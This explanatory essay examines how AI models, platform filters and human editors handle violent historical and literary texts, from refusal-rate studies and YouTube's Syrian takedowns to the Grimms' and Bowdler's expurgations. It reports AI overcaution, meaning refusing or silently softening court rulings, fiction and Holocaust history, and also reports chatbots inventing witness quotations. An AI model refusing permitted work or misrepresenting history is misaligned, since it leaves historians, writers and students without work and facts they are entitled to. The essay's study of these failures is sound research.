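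Refusal rates also changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication. A historian could find that a model that processed an archive in July refuses parts of it in September.

### Writing and screening fiction

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues ran real scripts from 81 popular American television shows through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use to check text. The version tested, since retired, flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG, a rating for shows that may be unsuitable for younger children. Violence scored far higher than any other category.

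The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from episode synopses. The endpoint flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. For five shows (*Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*), it flagged more than 45% of the models' scripts.

This doesn't show that the models' scripts were four times as acceptable as the real ones. The real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while the models' averaged under 600 in a pilot test, so the real ones had many more chances to include a fight. The models may also have left violence out. Some of GPT-4's scripts contained refusals to write the episode, and a refusal would presumably pass the filter.

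In ChatGPT at the time, some flagged text turned orange but stayed readable, while other flagged text disappeared behind a red notice. The endpoint did not distinguish between the two. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT would block much of the content of popular television, but their data don't show how much it would have hidden and how much it would only have marked.

OpenAI replaced the tested version within weeks, and the researchers found major changes in their early checks of the new one. Dai and colleagues recount that in February 2025 OpenAI also announced a policy that put more weight on "intellectual freedom". Together with the *Model Spec*'s exception for artistic gore and the newer reasoning classifiers, this should mean less fiction is blocked. But nobody seems to have repeated the television test on the newer system, so the 69% figure is best treated as a historical result.

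Writers' complaints give some idea of what such filters are like to use. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments, collected in October 2024, about creative work with six AI tools. Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the creative context. Writers of horror, fantasy and other fiction often reported that a tool had treated their work as harmful or violent. There were also scattered complaints about historical material and autobiographies.

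One user pointed out that a medieval story will probably contain fighting and can still be a good story. Another asked an image generator for a portrait and found that it had banned the word "headshot". For a third, the filter blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, and ChatGPT could not explain why. Some complained that stories came back bland or cheerful, which the researchers attribute mainly to how developers train the models rather than to filters. One person received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool.

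We can't use these complaints to estimate how often overblocking happens, because the researchers searched for posts containing words like "censor", "ban" and "refuse". Many of the complaints are also about images rather than text. Some people in the same discussions were glad of the filters, and the researchers found that the tools generally blocked malicious requests.

### Questions that only sound dangerous

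General tests of over-refusal mostly use short questions that contain alarming words. An early one, XSTest, has 250 harmless questions written by hand, some about historical atrocities. Wuhrmann and colleagues say current models have largely solved it, so its original results are mainly of historical interest.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest into XSB, a test with 340 harmless questions. Twenty-five are about historical events, such as the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 answered all 25. DeepSeek-Coder, a model for programming, refused 5, and Qwen2-VL, a model that also handles images, refused 12. None of the four refused any question that asked for a definition, even one about the chemical composition of the nerve agent sarin.

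Twenty-five questions are too few for precise rates. Suppose that a model would refuse 11% of all such questions. The chance that it would answer 25 randomly chosen ones without a single refusal is:

0.89^25 ≈ 5%

A perfect score is therefore good news, but it can't rule out a refusal rate of several per cent.

XSB also has 35 questions that give the model a fictional role, such as a mage who kills people through their dreams. DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them, Llama 3.3 refused 3, DeepSeek-Coder refused 13, and Qwen2-VL refused 17. The models did worse in longer conversations. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, including magical worlds and games, with 20 requests in each. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these requests on average, and DeepSeek-R1, which did best, fully complied with just over 60%.

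The set-up may have made these results look worse than they should. The models saw the description of the scenario only with the first request. With each later request, they saw up to four of their own previous answers. By the tenth request, a model might have had little sign that the murder it was asked to plan took place in a magical world. A novelist whose chat keeps its full history would probably have less trouble.

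In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals. For each model, they trained a small program to predict what the model would refuse and used it to find the words that triggered refusals. GPT-4o-mini then wrote prompts around those words, producing a test of 450,000 prompts called OverBench. Google's Gemma models refused most often, followed by Microsoft's Phi models, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused least. Larger Llama models refused less than smaller ones, but in the Gemma and Qwen families the larger models tended to refuse more.

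OverBench is made up of prompts chosen because they are likely to cause refusals, so its refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Its ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Gemma 3 models did worst on OverBench, but the newer Gemma 4 hardly ever refused a passage from a Swiss court. Llama 3.3 70B belongs to the group that did best on OverBench, yet it refused 6% to 7% of the severe court passages.

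### Why the figures differ so much

The gap between 0.07% for books and 44% for interviews partly reflects the task. Models had to talk about famous titles in one study and read graphic accounts in the speakers' own words in the other. But the studies also used very different models, and neither tested its models on the other's task, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the task and how much from the models. The court tests give better evidence that the task matters, because GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of requests to summarise the severe passages but only 7.0% of requests to translate them.

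The model's training seems to matter more than its size. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size and were given the same court paragraphs, but Llama refused 19% of them and Qwen almost none. Newer models often refuse less, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1, but GPT-OSS came out later than Llama 3.3 and refused about twice as many of the summaries.

Some tests also leave out part of the system. Kucherenko and colleagues ran their models on their own computer specifically to avoid any filters that a company might add. Mahomed and colleagues did roughly the reverse for the real television scripts, which went only to the classifier. Someone using a finished product may face both. Suppose that a classifier blocks 2% of harmless requests and the model refuses 3% of those that get through. The share of harmless requests that fail is then:

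1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%

A test of the model alone would report 3%, and it would entirely miss a block like the one that stopped "Raksha Bandhan".

Many of the figures are higher because of the choice of texts. The severe court passages were the worst 100 the researchers could find in over 15,000 documents, the vast majority of which contained nothing sensitive. A clerk translating rulings at random would see far fewer refusals, though one who worked only on sexual offences might see about as many as in the test.

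It also matters whether a study counts paragraphs or whole works, as with the book in 300 pieces. The 200 judgments that Kucherenko and colleagues used contain about eight paragraphs each. If Llama refuses 19% of paragraphs independently of one another, the chance that it refuses at least one paragraph in a judgment is:

1 − 0.81^8 ≈ 81%

Clustered refusals would lower this figure, but a clerk who needs complete judgments would still have a much worse experience than the 19% suggests.

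### The missing test of classics and archives

No published study seems to have given whole classic novels or archival documents to today's leading models and counted the failures. This is a large gap, since those are the texts that teachers and historians most want to use.

The most relevant test on old stories comes from *Kahaani* (Arif, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), but it is easy to misread. The researchers built a storytelling system for children and tested six models for checking whether stories were suitable. They used 100 stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Human raters had judged half of the stories suitable and half unsuitable. The researchers report "false positive" rates of 9% for GPT-4o and up to 42% for the other models.

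In that paper, a false positive is an unsuitable story that the model passed as suitable, which would be a false negative for a filter. The 9% therefore doesn't measure overblocking, and a model that rejected every story would have scored 0%. The paper doesn't report how many suitable stories the models rejected.

Other studies partly answer how often overblocking happens. The television audit used complete scripts, but it tested a classifier that OpenAI soon replaced. Tekgürler gave Gemini a real historical source, Osman Agha's memoirs, but only one sentence at a time. Arnett and colleagues ran old newspapers through a toxicity classifier rather than a chatbot.

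A useful test would run complete works through several current products, repeat each request a few times, and count refusals, blocked requests, and passages the model left out or toned down without notice. It would also need nonviolent works of the same age and length for comparison, because old spelling and bad scans can cause failures unrelated to violence.

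## What happens when the violence was real?

When the violence was real, a filter can block evidence of a crime, a survivor's testimony or material for a history lesson. Evidence may be the hardest of these to replace. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant over war crimes in Libya. Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria, told the human rights organisation WITNESS (2017) that it was the court's first public warrant based mostly on videos and social media posts. He added that such footage might be the only evidence that a violation happened at a particular time and place.

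*Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) cites the view of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, that testimony helps restore the victims' humanity, which is difficult to do with documents the perpetrators produced.

Teachers and lawyers need the perpetrators' own words. A lesson about propaganda has to include some propaganda, and a prosecutor wants to see the order to kill. The sentence most likely to trigger a filter may therefore be the main reason for keeping the document.

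The best-documented cases come from social media platforms, which were filtering historical material years before chatbots became popular. Their filters also handle photographs and video, and look for hate speech and extremism as well as violence, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a chatbot would wrongly block historical material.

### What the platforms took down

In the days before 4 July 2018, the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, posted the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in 12 parts. Facebook blocked one part as hate speech. Fortune (2018) reported that the managing editor, Casey Stinnett, suspected the phrase "the merciless Indian Savages" was the problem. According to Snopes, Facebook restored the post a day later, after employees decided that the algorithm had missed the context.

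Stinnett admitted that a good deal of the passage "could be thought hateful", and a classifier that labelled it hostile to Native Americans would have been right. Blocking it was still a mistake, because people who want to understand the country's founding need to read the whole document, including the racism.

In June 2019, YouTube introduced a stricter hate speech policy and removed thousands of videos and channels that featured Holocaust denial or Nazi ideology. It also banned the channel of Scott Allsop, a history teacher in Romania who hosted archive footage of Nazi propaganda for students, apparently by mistake, according to BuzzFeed News' *This History Teacher Had His Educational YouTube Channel Banned*. YouTube also removed clips of Hitler's speeches and videos that explained the dangers of white supremacism, according to the Information Professionals Association's *How YouTube Erased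 History in its Battle Against White Supremacy*. Some of the people who complained about the removals had lobbied YouTube to change its practices.

The Syrian losses were far larger. In June 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to search for objectionable videos. WITNESS noted that by August, YouTube reported it had taken down over 75% of the videos removed for violent extremism in the past month before any person flagged them. That figure reflects how much YouTube relied on software, but it doesn't measure how often the software was wrong.

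Al-Khatib's database covered about 900 groups and individuals, and some 180 channels connected with Syria had closed since June, The New Arab reported. The Syrian Archive got back about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos, or roughly 20,000 per channel, so closing a single channel could remove a large body of evidence. Another 150,000 videos awaited a decision. By March 2021 the group had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos, a fraction of the deleted material, according to an AFP report published by SpaceWar.

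Some of the videos that YouTube removed were presumably real propaganda, so the totals don't give an error rate. The restored videos are better evidence of overblocking, because YouTube reversed its own decisions. An automated filter can't tell Islamic State propaganda from a video that documents a government's atrocities, as Dia Kayyali, who worked on preserving such footage, told the Columbia Journalism Review. Sometimes the propaganda and the evidence are the same video, since some of the groups that lost material collect extremist videos as evidence.

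The Auschwitz Museum's case was less serious than it first appeared. On 12 April 2024, the museum announced that Facebook had flagged 21 of its posts, which contained pictures and life stories of people imprisoned in the camp. Notes from Poland (2024) reported that the alleged violations included nudity, hate speech and violence. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Facebook flagged a post about Marie Sachnowitz, a Norwegian Jewish woman murdered in a gas chamber, for "adult nudity and sexual activity", and one about Berek Anataba, a Polish Jewish man who died at the camp, for "bullying and harassment".

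Meta, which owns Facebook, apologised. It said it had sent the notices by mistake and had "never actually demoted" the posts, according to Futurism. If so, the notices were insulting false positives but not overblocking, because people could still see the posts. But the museum also complained that Facebook had removed a post about Jewish children from an orphanage in Izieu, France, and Meta's statement about demotion doesn't explain that removal.

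### Quoting the perpetrator

The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, examined quotation more closely in two decisions. *Wampum belt* concerns an Indigenous artist in North America who, in August 2021, posted a picture of a belt woven from shells, depicting the story of Kamloops, a former residential school in Canada where a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves that May. At least 4,100 children died while attending such schools, many from mistreatment or neglect. The artist titled the work "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoting Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first US federal boarding school for Native Americans.

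Two classifiers together triggered a human review of the post, although no user had reported it. One analysed the content and gave only low confidence that it was hate speech. The other used contextual signals to predict that many people would see it. A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region wrongly removed the post, and a second reviewer in the same region upheld the removal when the artist appealed. Meta could not explain the mistakes, and its reviewers do not record their reasons.

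The more people a post seems likely to reach, the less suspicious it has to look before Meta sends it for review. This makes sense, since hate speech does more harm if many people see it, but the Board pointed out that it also increases the risk of removing powerful art that opposes hate.

The rest of the post should have made the title's meaning clear. The artist had put the title in quotation marks, listed scenes such as "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home", and stated that the only purpose was to raise awareness. Comments showed that readers had understood. Meta told the Board that a reviewer would not have needed to know where the phrase came from. The Board thought the post as a whole was clear even without the statement of purpose.

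Meta's internal guidance may have contributed to the error. Meta told reviewers to lean towards removal if the user's intent was unclear, and gave them little help distinguishing hate speech from a quotation that condemns it.

Meta also could not tell how common such errors were. It measured the overall accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but reviewers marked each post only as violating or not. They did not record when a post was acceptable because it quoted hate speech to condemn it, so Meta had no ready sample of such posts to check. The Board warned that a system that was accurate on average could still do badly on these posts.

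The Board made three recommendations. It asked Meta to measure its accuracy on art and on posts about human rights violations, and to find out whether a reviewer's location matters. It also asked Meta to test whether second reviewers do better if they know the user has appealed. Finally, it asked Meta to notify users promptly, because the artist had waited more than a month to learn that the post was back. Meta later carried out the accuracy assessment, according to a summary of the Oversight Board's *Political Korean Poem* (2024).

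The Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022) deals with a more difficult quotation. In April 2022, a Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body in a street in Bucha, Ukraine. The user argued that the Russian army had become fascist and that Ukrainians might now want to repeat the revenge that Soviet soldiers took on Germany. The post ended with lines from Konstantin Simonov's Second World War poem "Kill him!", including "kill at least one of them as soon as you can".

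Another user reported the post as violent and graphic, and two human reviewers in turn judged it hate speech. The decision doesn't mention a classifier. Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case, then covered the photograph with a warning screen.

Meta argued that the poem called for violence against Nazis, whom its rules do not protect. The Board found this unrealistic, because the user had compared Russian soldiers to Nazis and some readers might take the poem as a call to kill Russian soldiers today. It still allowed the post, because the post as a whole was mainly a warning about a cycle of violence, and the poem described a state of mind without encouraging it. The user had also accused soldiers of specific acts in a specific war, and had not attacked Russians for their nationality.

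The Board had reached the opposite result in a case from Tigray, a region of Ethiopia, where it upheld the removal of a post by a regional government ministry with about 260,000 followers. The post explicitly called for killing soldiers who did not surrender. Simonov's words are about as harsh, but the ministry was an official body giving an instruction during a war, and someone might well have followed it.

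Board members disagreed about the warning screen. A majority rejected it because the photograph showed no blood or wounds, and Meta's internal guidance required a visible sign of violence. A minority supported it out of concern for the dignity of the dead and the effect on viewers.

Some of the rules that protected the post appeared only in Meta's internal guidance. The Board recommended publishing them so that users would know they may warn of possible violence or condemn threats. It accepted that this might help some people evade the rules but thought clarity mattered more. It also asked Meta to explain publicly how it decides that an image shows a violent death, and to consider letting adults choose whether to see graphic images and whether to have warnings.

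A reviewer can apply such rules only after seeing the whole work. In the Oversight Board case *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta wrongly removed part of a post that spread a political poem across several images, because human moderators had assessed only the image that contained slurs.

### Chatbots that soften history

A chatbot can also leave out the violence without blocking anything. *Collective Memory Lapse* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2026) describes a game about the Austrian village of Rechnitz, where local Nazi officials massacred 180 Hungarian Jews in March 1945. A language model narrates the events to a time-travelling investigator, who can witness them but not change them. The researchers told the model to keep strictly to the historical facts.

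When the researchers played the game themselves, the model never described the killing. It wrote that men carried out their tasks "with mechanical precision", without stating what the tasks were. When they asked why, the model replied that describing such acts in detail "violates safety and content rules".

Leaving out the details of a massacre can be a legitimate artistic choice, as in the Austrian writer Elfriede Jelinek's play about Rechnitz. The researchers objected to the model's version because its vague, mysterious tone trivialised the event and resembled the mixture of rumour and silence in Austria after the war. But the omission occurred in one trial of a prototype, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so we can't be sure that a safety rule caused it.

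The Anne Frank chatbot criticised in January 2025, which the Utah company SchoolAI had built for schools, had a different problem. Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, reports that it avoided blaming the Nazis when the historian Henrik Schönemann tried it. "Instead of focusing on blame", it suggested remembering the importance of learning from the past. Schönemann called the bot "a kind of grave-robbing" that violated "every premise of Holocaust-education".

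In *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), SchoolAI blamed its own instructions rather than a filter. The company said it had told the bot to keep its answers short, stay in character and focus on the lesson's theme. When someone asked "Who killed you?", the bot answered that it had died of illness in a concentration camp, then turned to "building a better future". After SchoolAI changed the instructions, the bot's answer named the Bergen-Belsen camp and mentioned the family's deportation, and a note outside the role-play identified the Nazis as responsible for the Holocaust.

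The new answer is better, but the character still ends by claiming that "despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people". Frank wrote her famous line about people being good at heart while she was in hiding, before her arrest. The bot presents it as her view of what happened afterwards, but the diary provides no evidence for that.

Role-play can also make perpetrators seem better than they were. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* describes an earlier app in which simulated Nazis apologised for the Holocaust, although the people they were based on never repented. A student who used it could get a false idea of what those people believed.

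Some softening seems to be stylistic. A laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, led by Todd Presner, reports in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) that chatbots often give accurate facts about well-documented events. But they also tend to play down important information, avoid politically charged terms and turn atrocities into stories with a hopeful lesson. The laboratory uses the term "Holocaust vibe" for accounts that feel right but have no firm basis in the sources. The essay gives examples of stock phrases, such as "beacon of hope", but doesn't measure how common the problem is.

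In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard in three languages and collected 666 answers. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian contained a moralising statement, compared with 20% to 25% of Bing Chat's. When the questions were about atrocities against Ukrainians, over 60% of Bing Chat's answers in Ukrainian contained such a statement, but none of its answers in English did.

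These figures are a poor measure of softening, because the researchers counted any answer that used a word such as "horrific", which fairly describes a massacre. A lecture about tolerance is a problem mainly if it replaces the facts. The researchers also asked each question only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. All three products have changed a lot since then.

Most people still don't learn about the Holocaust from chatbots. Makhortykh reports in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had used one for this purpose, in a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in each country. The UCL Centre for Holocaust Education (2026) found that 86.1% of 2,778 British school students had not. But even a small share of a country's students is a large number of people, and a student new to the subject is unlikely to notice what an answer leaves out.

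### When history is a cover

A filter that let through anything labelled as history would be easy to exploit. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* concerns an Instagram picture that listed false claims about the Holocaust as facts, including one suggesting that the infrastructure for the killing was built only after the war. Meta first left the post up, then removed it as hate speech. Because such a list needs no threats, gore or slurs, a violence classifier might well rate it less violent than an honest description of a gas chamber.

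Chatbots can also repeat denial of real atrocities. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with questions based on common denialist claims about four atrocities. The models were generally accurate about the Holocaust but more likely to accept a denialist framing of the Cambodian genocide. The researchers think the amount of training data matters. About 20% of web content is in English, but only 0.12% is in Khmer, Cambodia's main language.

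A refusal can be better than an answer. Bard made false claims in response to more than half of the questions that Makhortykh and colleagues asked it, and supported some of those claims with quotations from witnesses who never existed. The researchers suggest that chatbots should decline to answer when they lack the information. Unlike a rule against violent subjects, this would allow a graphic but well-documented account of a massacre while stopping an invented account of a little-known one.

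Memorials have also asked platforms to be stricter. Possin's *Ergebnisbericht zu AI Slop*, a 2026 report for the memorial at the former Neuengamme concentration camp in Germany, examines AI-generated posts about the Holocaust and links to an open letter that calls for consistent action against such falsifications on social media. But removing every AI-generated image of the Holocaust would also remove some educational material. Axelrod reports in *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* that in June 2025 the World Jewish Congress published an AI-generated clip of Anne Frank writing at a desk as part of an educational campaign. Educators disagree about whether the clip helps people remember or misleads them.

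An archive and a recruiter may hold the same propaganda video, so a filter that examines only the file can't distinguish their uses of it. An archive keeps a record of who made the video, when and for what purpose, and provides the video with that record to people who come looking for it. A recruiter removes the record, adds an appeal to join and sends the video to people who might be persuaded.

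YouTube is both an archive and a broadcaster, so its attempts to stop extremist videos from spreading also removed evidence. A platform can separate these functions by hiding a video from the public while keeping a copy for investigators. The return of 400,000 Syrian videos shows that platforms can remove videos from view without destroying them.

A language model that helps a historian date and summarise a box of Nazi leaflets is doing archival work, because it does not put the leaflets in front of new readers. Translation is less clear. An accurate translation of a recruiting pamphlet would help a court, but it would also give a recruiter who already has the original a version that people in another country can read. The model could put the source and date at the top, which would help the court, but a recruiter could easily delete them.

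## What was cut from fairy tales and classics, and why?

Long before software could filter stories, human editors removed or rewrote passages they thought unsuitable, a practice called expurgation. Many of their old editions survive, so we can check what they changed. The best-known case is the fairy tale collection of the brothers Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm. Wilhelm, the main editor, removed sex more readily than violence, and he made some of the violence worse. The common story that the Grimms started with savage folk tales and made them gentler with each edition is therefore only partly true.

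### The Grimms, 1812 to 1857

The Grimms were librarians and scholars of old German literature who wanted to record folk tales before people forgot them. They published 86 tales in 1812 and another 70 in 1815, and six revised editions followed, the last in 1857. Zipes (2012) points out in *The Forgotten Tales of the Brothers Grimm* that most people don't know the first edition. Its tales are shorter and blunter than the later versions, with almost no description, and the brothers printed them with prefaces and notes for scholars.

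Even the first edition of the Grimms' tales was selective. World Literature Today's *Grimm Beginnings* quotes the Grimm scholar Heinz Rölleke as saying that the brothers only ever wanted well-told texts "free of obscenity and class hatred". Some parents still found that edition too rough. In the preface to the second edition, in 1819, the Grimms said they had carefully removed every expression unsuitable for children, and that parents who still found something embarrassing could choose which tales to pass on.

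"Rapunzel" shows what they had in mind. In *Rapunzel* (2000), the translator D. L. Ashliman sets the first and last versions side by side.

| | 1812 | 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| **The prince's visits** | The couple live "in joy and pleasure" | He asks her to marry him, and she says yes |
| **How Rapunzel gives them away** | She asks why her clothes have become too tight | She asks why the old woman is harder to pull up than the prince |
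| **In the wilderness** | She gives birth to twins | She "suffered greatly" |
| **The prince's fall from the tower** | He loses his sight | Thorns poke out his eyes |

Wilhelm even removed the pregnancy of Rapunzel's mother, who was married. In the 1812 version, her husband excuses his theft from the garden by saying she is pregnant, but in 1857 he mentions only her craving for the plant. The editing wasn't thorough, because Rapunzel's twins still appear without explanation at the end of the 1857 version. The violence became more graphic, and the sorceress now taunts the prince that the cat will scratch his eyes out.

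Wilhelm also changed who commits the violence. In the 1812 edition, Snow White's own mother envies her beauty and wants her dead. In later editions, the villain is her stepmother. The mother in "Hansel and Gretel" became a stepmother in the fourth edition, in 1840, though even the final text still calls her "the mother" in places. Zipes thinks the brothers made these changes because they held motherhood sacred. Hansel and Gretel's ordeal hardly changed, since their parents still abandon them in the forest and the witch still plans to eat them.

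### The children who played at slaughtering

The Grimms dropped some tales altogether. The most notorious is "How Some Children Played at Slaughtering", a pair of short stories that the Center for History and New Media reprints in full. In one, children of five and six play at butchers. The boy playing the butcher cuts the throat of the boy playing the pig while a girl catches the blood in a bowl. The town council can't decide what to do with the killer, so a judge offers him an apple and a gold coin. If he takes the coin, he will die. He laughs and takes the apple, and the council lets him go.

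In the other story, a boy kills his little brother in the same game. Their mother stabs the killer in a rage, then finds that her baby has drowned in the bath while she was away. She hangs herself, and her husband dies of grief.

*Kleist's Berliner Abendblätter and the Grimms' "How Some Children Played at Slaughtering"* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the writer Achim von Arnim told the Grimms about a mother who complained that she couldn't give her children a book with such a story in it. Wilhelm replied that he had heard the tale from his own mother and that it had made him careful when playing. The brothers nevertheless left both stories out of the 1819 edition.

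Scholars usually say the tale was cut because it was too violent. Johnson doubts this because every edition kept "The Juniper Tree", in which a woman beheads her stepson and serves him to his father in a stew. Johnson thinks the Grimms were building a shared German past for respectable middle-class families and wanted stories in which hardship leads to a reward. The tale didn't fit because in it a child kills another and walks away laughing.

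Johnson's objection shows that violence alone was not enough to get a tale dropped, but violence may still have contributed. In "The Juniper Tree" the boy comes back to life, and a millstone crushes his stepmother. In the slaughtering stories nobody comes back to life, and a child could copy the game with a kitchen knife. Wilhelm defended the tale as a warning about something children might really do.

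The Grimms cut the other missing tales for various reasons. Humanities' *How the Grimm Brothers Saved the Fairy Tale* (2015) reports that they dropped "The Stepmother" partly for its cruelty, but "The Faithful Animals" because it came from a Mongolian collection. They considered "Bluebeard", about a man who murders his wives, too French, but kept "Fitcher's Bird", in which a sorcerer chops up young women who enter a forbidden room. The tales they removed are therefore a poor guide to what they thought too violent for children.

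### Less sex, more punishment

In *The Hard Facts of the Grimms' Fairy Tales*, first published in 1987, Harvard scholar of German literature Maria Tatar found that Wilhelm Grimm systematically removed sex but often kept or intensified violence, especially when it served as revenge on a villain. Greenspan, writing for History.com, notes that the Grimms removed the night the princess spends with her suitor in "The Frog King". They also dropped "Hans Dumm", in which a man makes a princess pregnant by wishing it.

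"Cinderella" is the clearest case of added violence. In the 1812 version, the stepsisters already cut off parts of their feet to fit the slipper, but the story ends when the prince finds the right bride. The Grimms added a punishment in 1819. In Ashliman's translation, *Cinderella*, the sisters come to the wedding hoping to share in Cinderella's good fortune, and pigeons peck out one eye from each of them on the way into the church and the other on the way out. In the final sentence, the blinding is their punishment for wickedness and falsehood.

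The Grimms added one of their most gruesome scenes to the same edition from which they claimed to have removed everything unsuitable for children. They do not seem to have seen a contradiction. They called the collection a manual of education, and a punishment teaches a lesson, whereas a pregnancy outside marriage might set children a bad example. A filter that measured only violence would probably rate the children's version as more violent than the scholars' version.

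Popular accounts often miss this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grimm brothers' first edition stories are released in English* describes the familiar versions as "toned down a little from the even scarier originals". Even critics disagree about Wilhelm Grimm's attitude to violence. One writer in The New York Review of Books says he was "trying to lighten the cruelty", while another, reviewing Tatar's book there, concludes that violence bothered him little.

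Both can point to real examples, because the Grimms' versions of some tales are gentler than Charles Perrault's French ones and others are harsher. Perrault's "Little Red Riding Hood" of 1697 ends when the wolf eats the girl, but the Grimms have a huntsman cut her out alive. They also left out the second half of Perrault's "Sleeping Beauty", in which the prince's mother, an ogress, orders a cook to serve up her grandchildren. But their "Cinderella" is far harsher than Perrault's, in which nobody loses a toe or an eye and the heroine forgives her stepsisters and finds them husbands.

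### English translations and films

The Grimms' reputation for steadily softening their tales better fits their English translators. Edgar Taylor published the first English selection in 1823. According to the blog Tales of Faerie (2013), it contained 31 of 161 tales, and Taylor removed or toned down gory revenge, premarital sex and the Devil. In the German, Snow White's stepmother has to dance in red-hot iron shoes until she dies, while in Taylor's version she chokes with rage and dies.

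Taylor argued that modern taste had become fastidious, particularly about books that might attract young readers. He wrote in his preface that he had left out some stories of great merit for this reason and had tried to record his alterations in the notes. Adults who read the notes could learn of many changes that a child would miss.

A 1905 printing of *Grimm's Fairy Tales*, translated by Taylor and Marian Edwardes, softens only some of the violence. One sister still cuts off her big toe, but the mother only squeezes the other's heel into the shoe "till the blood came". The story ends with a dove perched on the heroine's shoulder and omits the punishment of blinding, which in effect restores the 1812 ending.

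English translators also made changes for religious reasons. The preface to *Household Stories*, a Victorian translation, says the book leaves out a few pieces that English mothers might object to, mainly because they mix "the sacred and profane". Other translators turned the Devil into an ogre or a dwarf. A violence filter isn't designed to catch either kind of content.

In the twentieth century, film made the gentler versions standard. Disney's *Snow White* (1937) replaces the queen's death in red-hot shoes with a fall from a cliff. Its *Cinderella* (1950) has no mutilation, but it follows Perrault's version, which is more than a century older than the Grimms'. Many picture books also leave out the violence, and in some, Little Red Riding Hood's grandmother hides in a cupboard instead of being eaten. National Geographic's *Brothers Grimm fairy tales were never meant for kids* (2019) contrasts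 the Disney-style Cinderella with the Grimms' version, in which eyes are pecked out, so readers could easily assume that the violent version came first.

Tatar does not think a fairy tale has an original that later tellers must protect. An extract from the same book, *Growing Up Grimm* (2012), says a fairy tale has no "correct" form and adapts to each culture that adopts it. Zipes calls it ridiculous to criticise the Grimms for producing inauthentic tales, since nobody can write down a spoken story without changing it. These are good arguments for letting people retell "Cinderella" as they like, but they don't apply to a scholar's edition of the 1812 text, or to any other work with a fixed wording and a known author.

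### Shakespeare without blushes

The word "bowdlerise", meaning to expurgate clumsily, comes from the Bowdler family's expurgated editions of Shakespeare. Henrietta Bowdler published *The Family Shakspeare* anonymously in 1807, with 20 plays. Her brother Thomas published an expanded edition under his own name in 1818, with 36.

Thomas Bowdler admired Shakespeare and wanted a father to be able to read the plays aloud to his family without coming across a word that would make somebody blush. According to the title page of his edition, nothing was added to the text, and the only omissions were what could not "with propriety" be read aloud in a family. But the editors also replaced some words, for example changing "God" to "Heaven" in oaths.

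Like the Grimms, Bowdler was more concerned with sex than violence. He kept Macbeth's murder of his king and Othello's killing of his wife, but removed the prostitute Doll Tearsheet from *Henry IV, Part 2*. He found *Othello* almost impossible to clean up because the plot depends on talk of adultery. He advised readers who still thought it unfit for the family to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet", which would keep it from the children without further rewriting.

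Bowdler later argued that nobody should speak or print a word if the first impression it gives is obscene, and that any such word already in print should be erased. C4's filter applied much the same rule to web pages, also without regard for context.

The poet Algernon Swinburne nevertheless thought that nobody had served Shakespeare better than the man who made it possible to give the plays to children. Some families would presumably not have read them aloud in any other form. Readers could also see from the title page that text had been omitted, and they could buy the full text from another publisher.

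### The Comics Code

The American comics industry went much further in 1954, when publishers agreed on a code for what artists could draw. That year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which argued that crime and horror comics helped turn children into delinquents, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the subject. To avoid outside regulation, publishers formed an association that checked comics before printing and put a seal on those it approved. Many distributors would not carry a comic without the seal, even though the code was not a law.

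The Code required that good always triumph over evil and that criminals be punished. It banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and prohibited scenes of vampires, werewolves, torture and cannibalism. Read literally, it would have prevented a faithful comic of "The Juniper Tree". The slaughtering story would also have broken the rule about punishment, because the boy who takes the apple goes unpunished. The blinding of Cinderella's stepsisters would have satisfied that rule, though perhaps not the one against gruesome scenes.

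Wertham worked with troubled children, including many from poor families in Harlem, and believed that comics were harming them, not just that comics were in bad taste. He thought the publishers' Code inadequate and wanted a law against selling violent comics to children. The Code was harsher in one respect, because it put the same limits on approved comics for all readers, while his law would have left adults free to buy violent ones.

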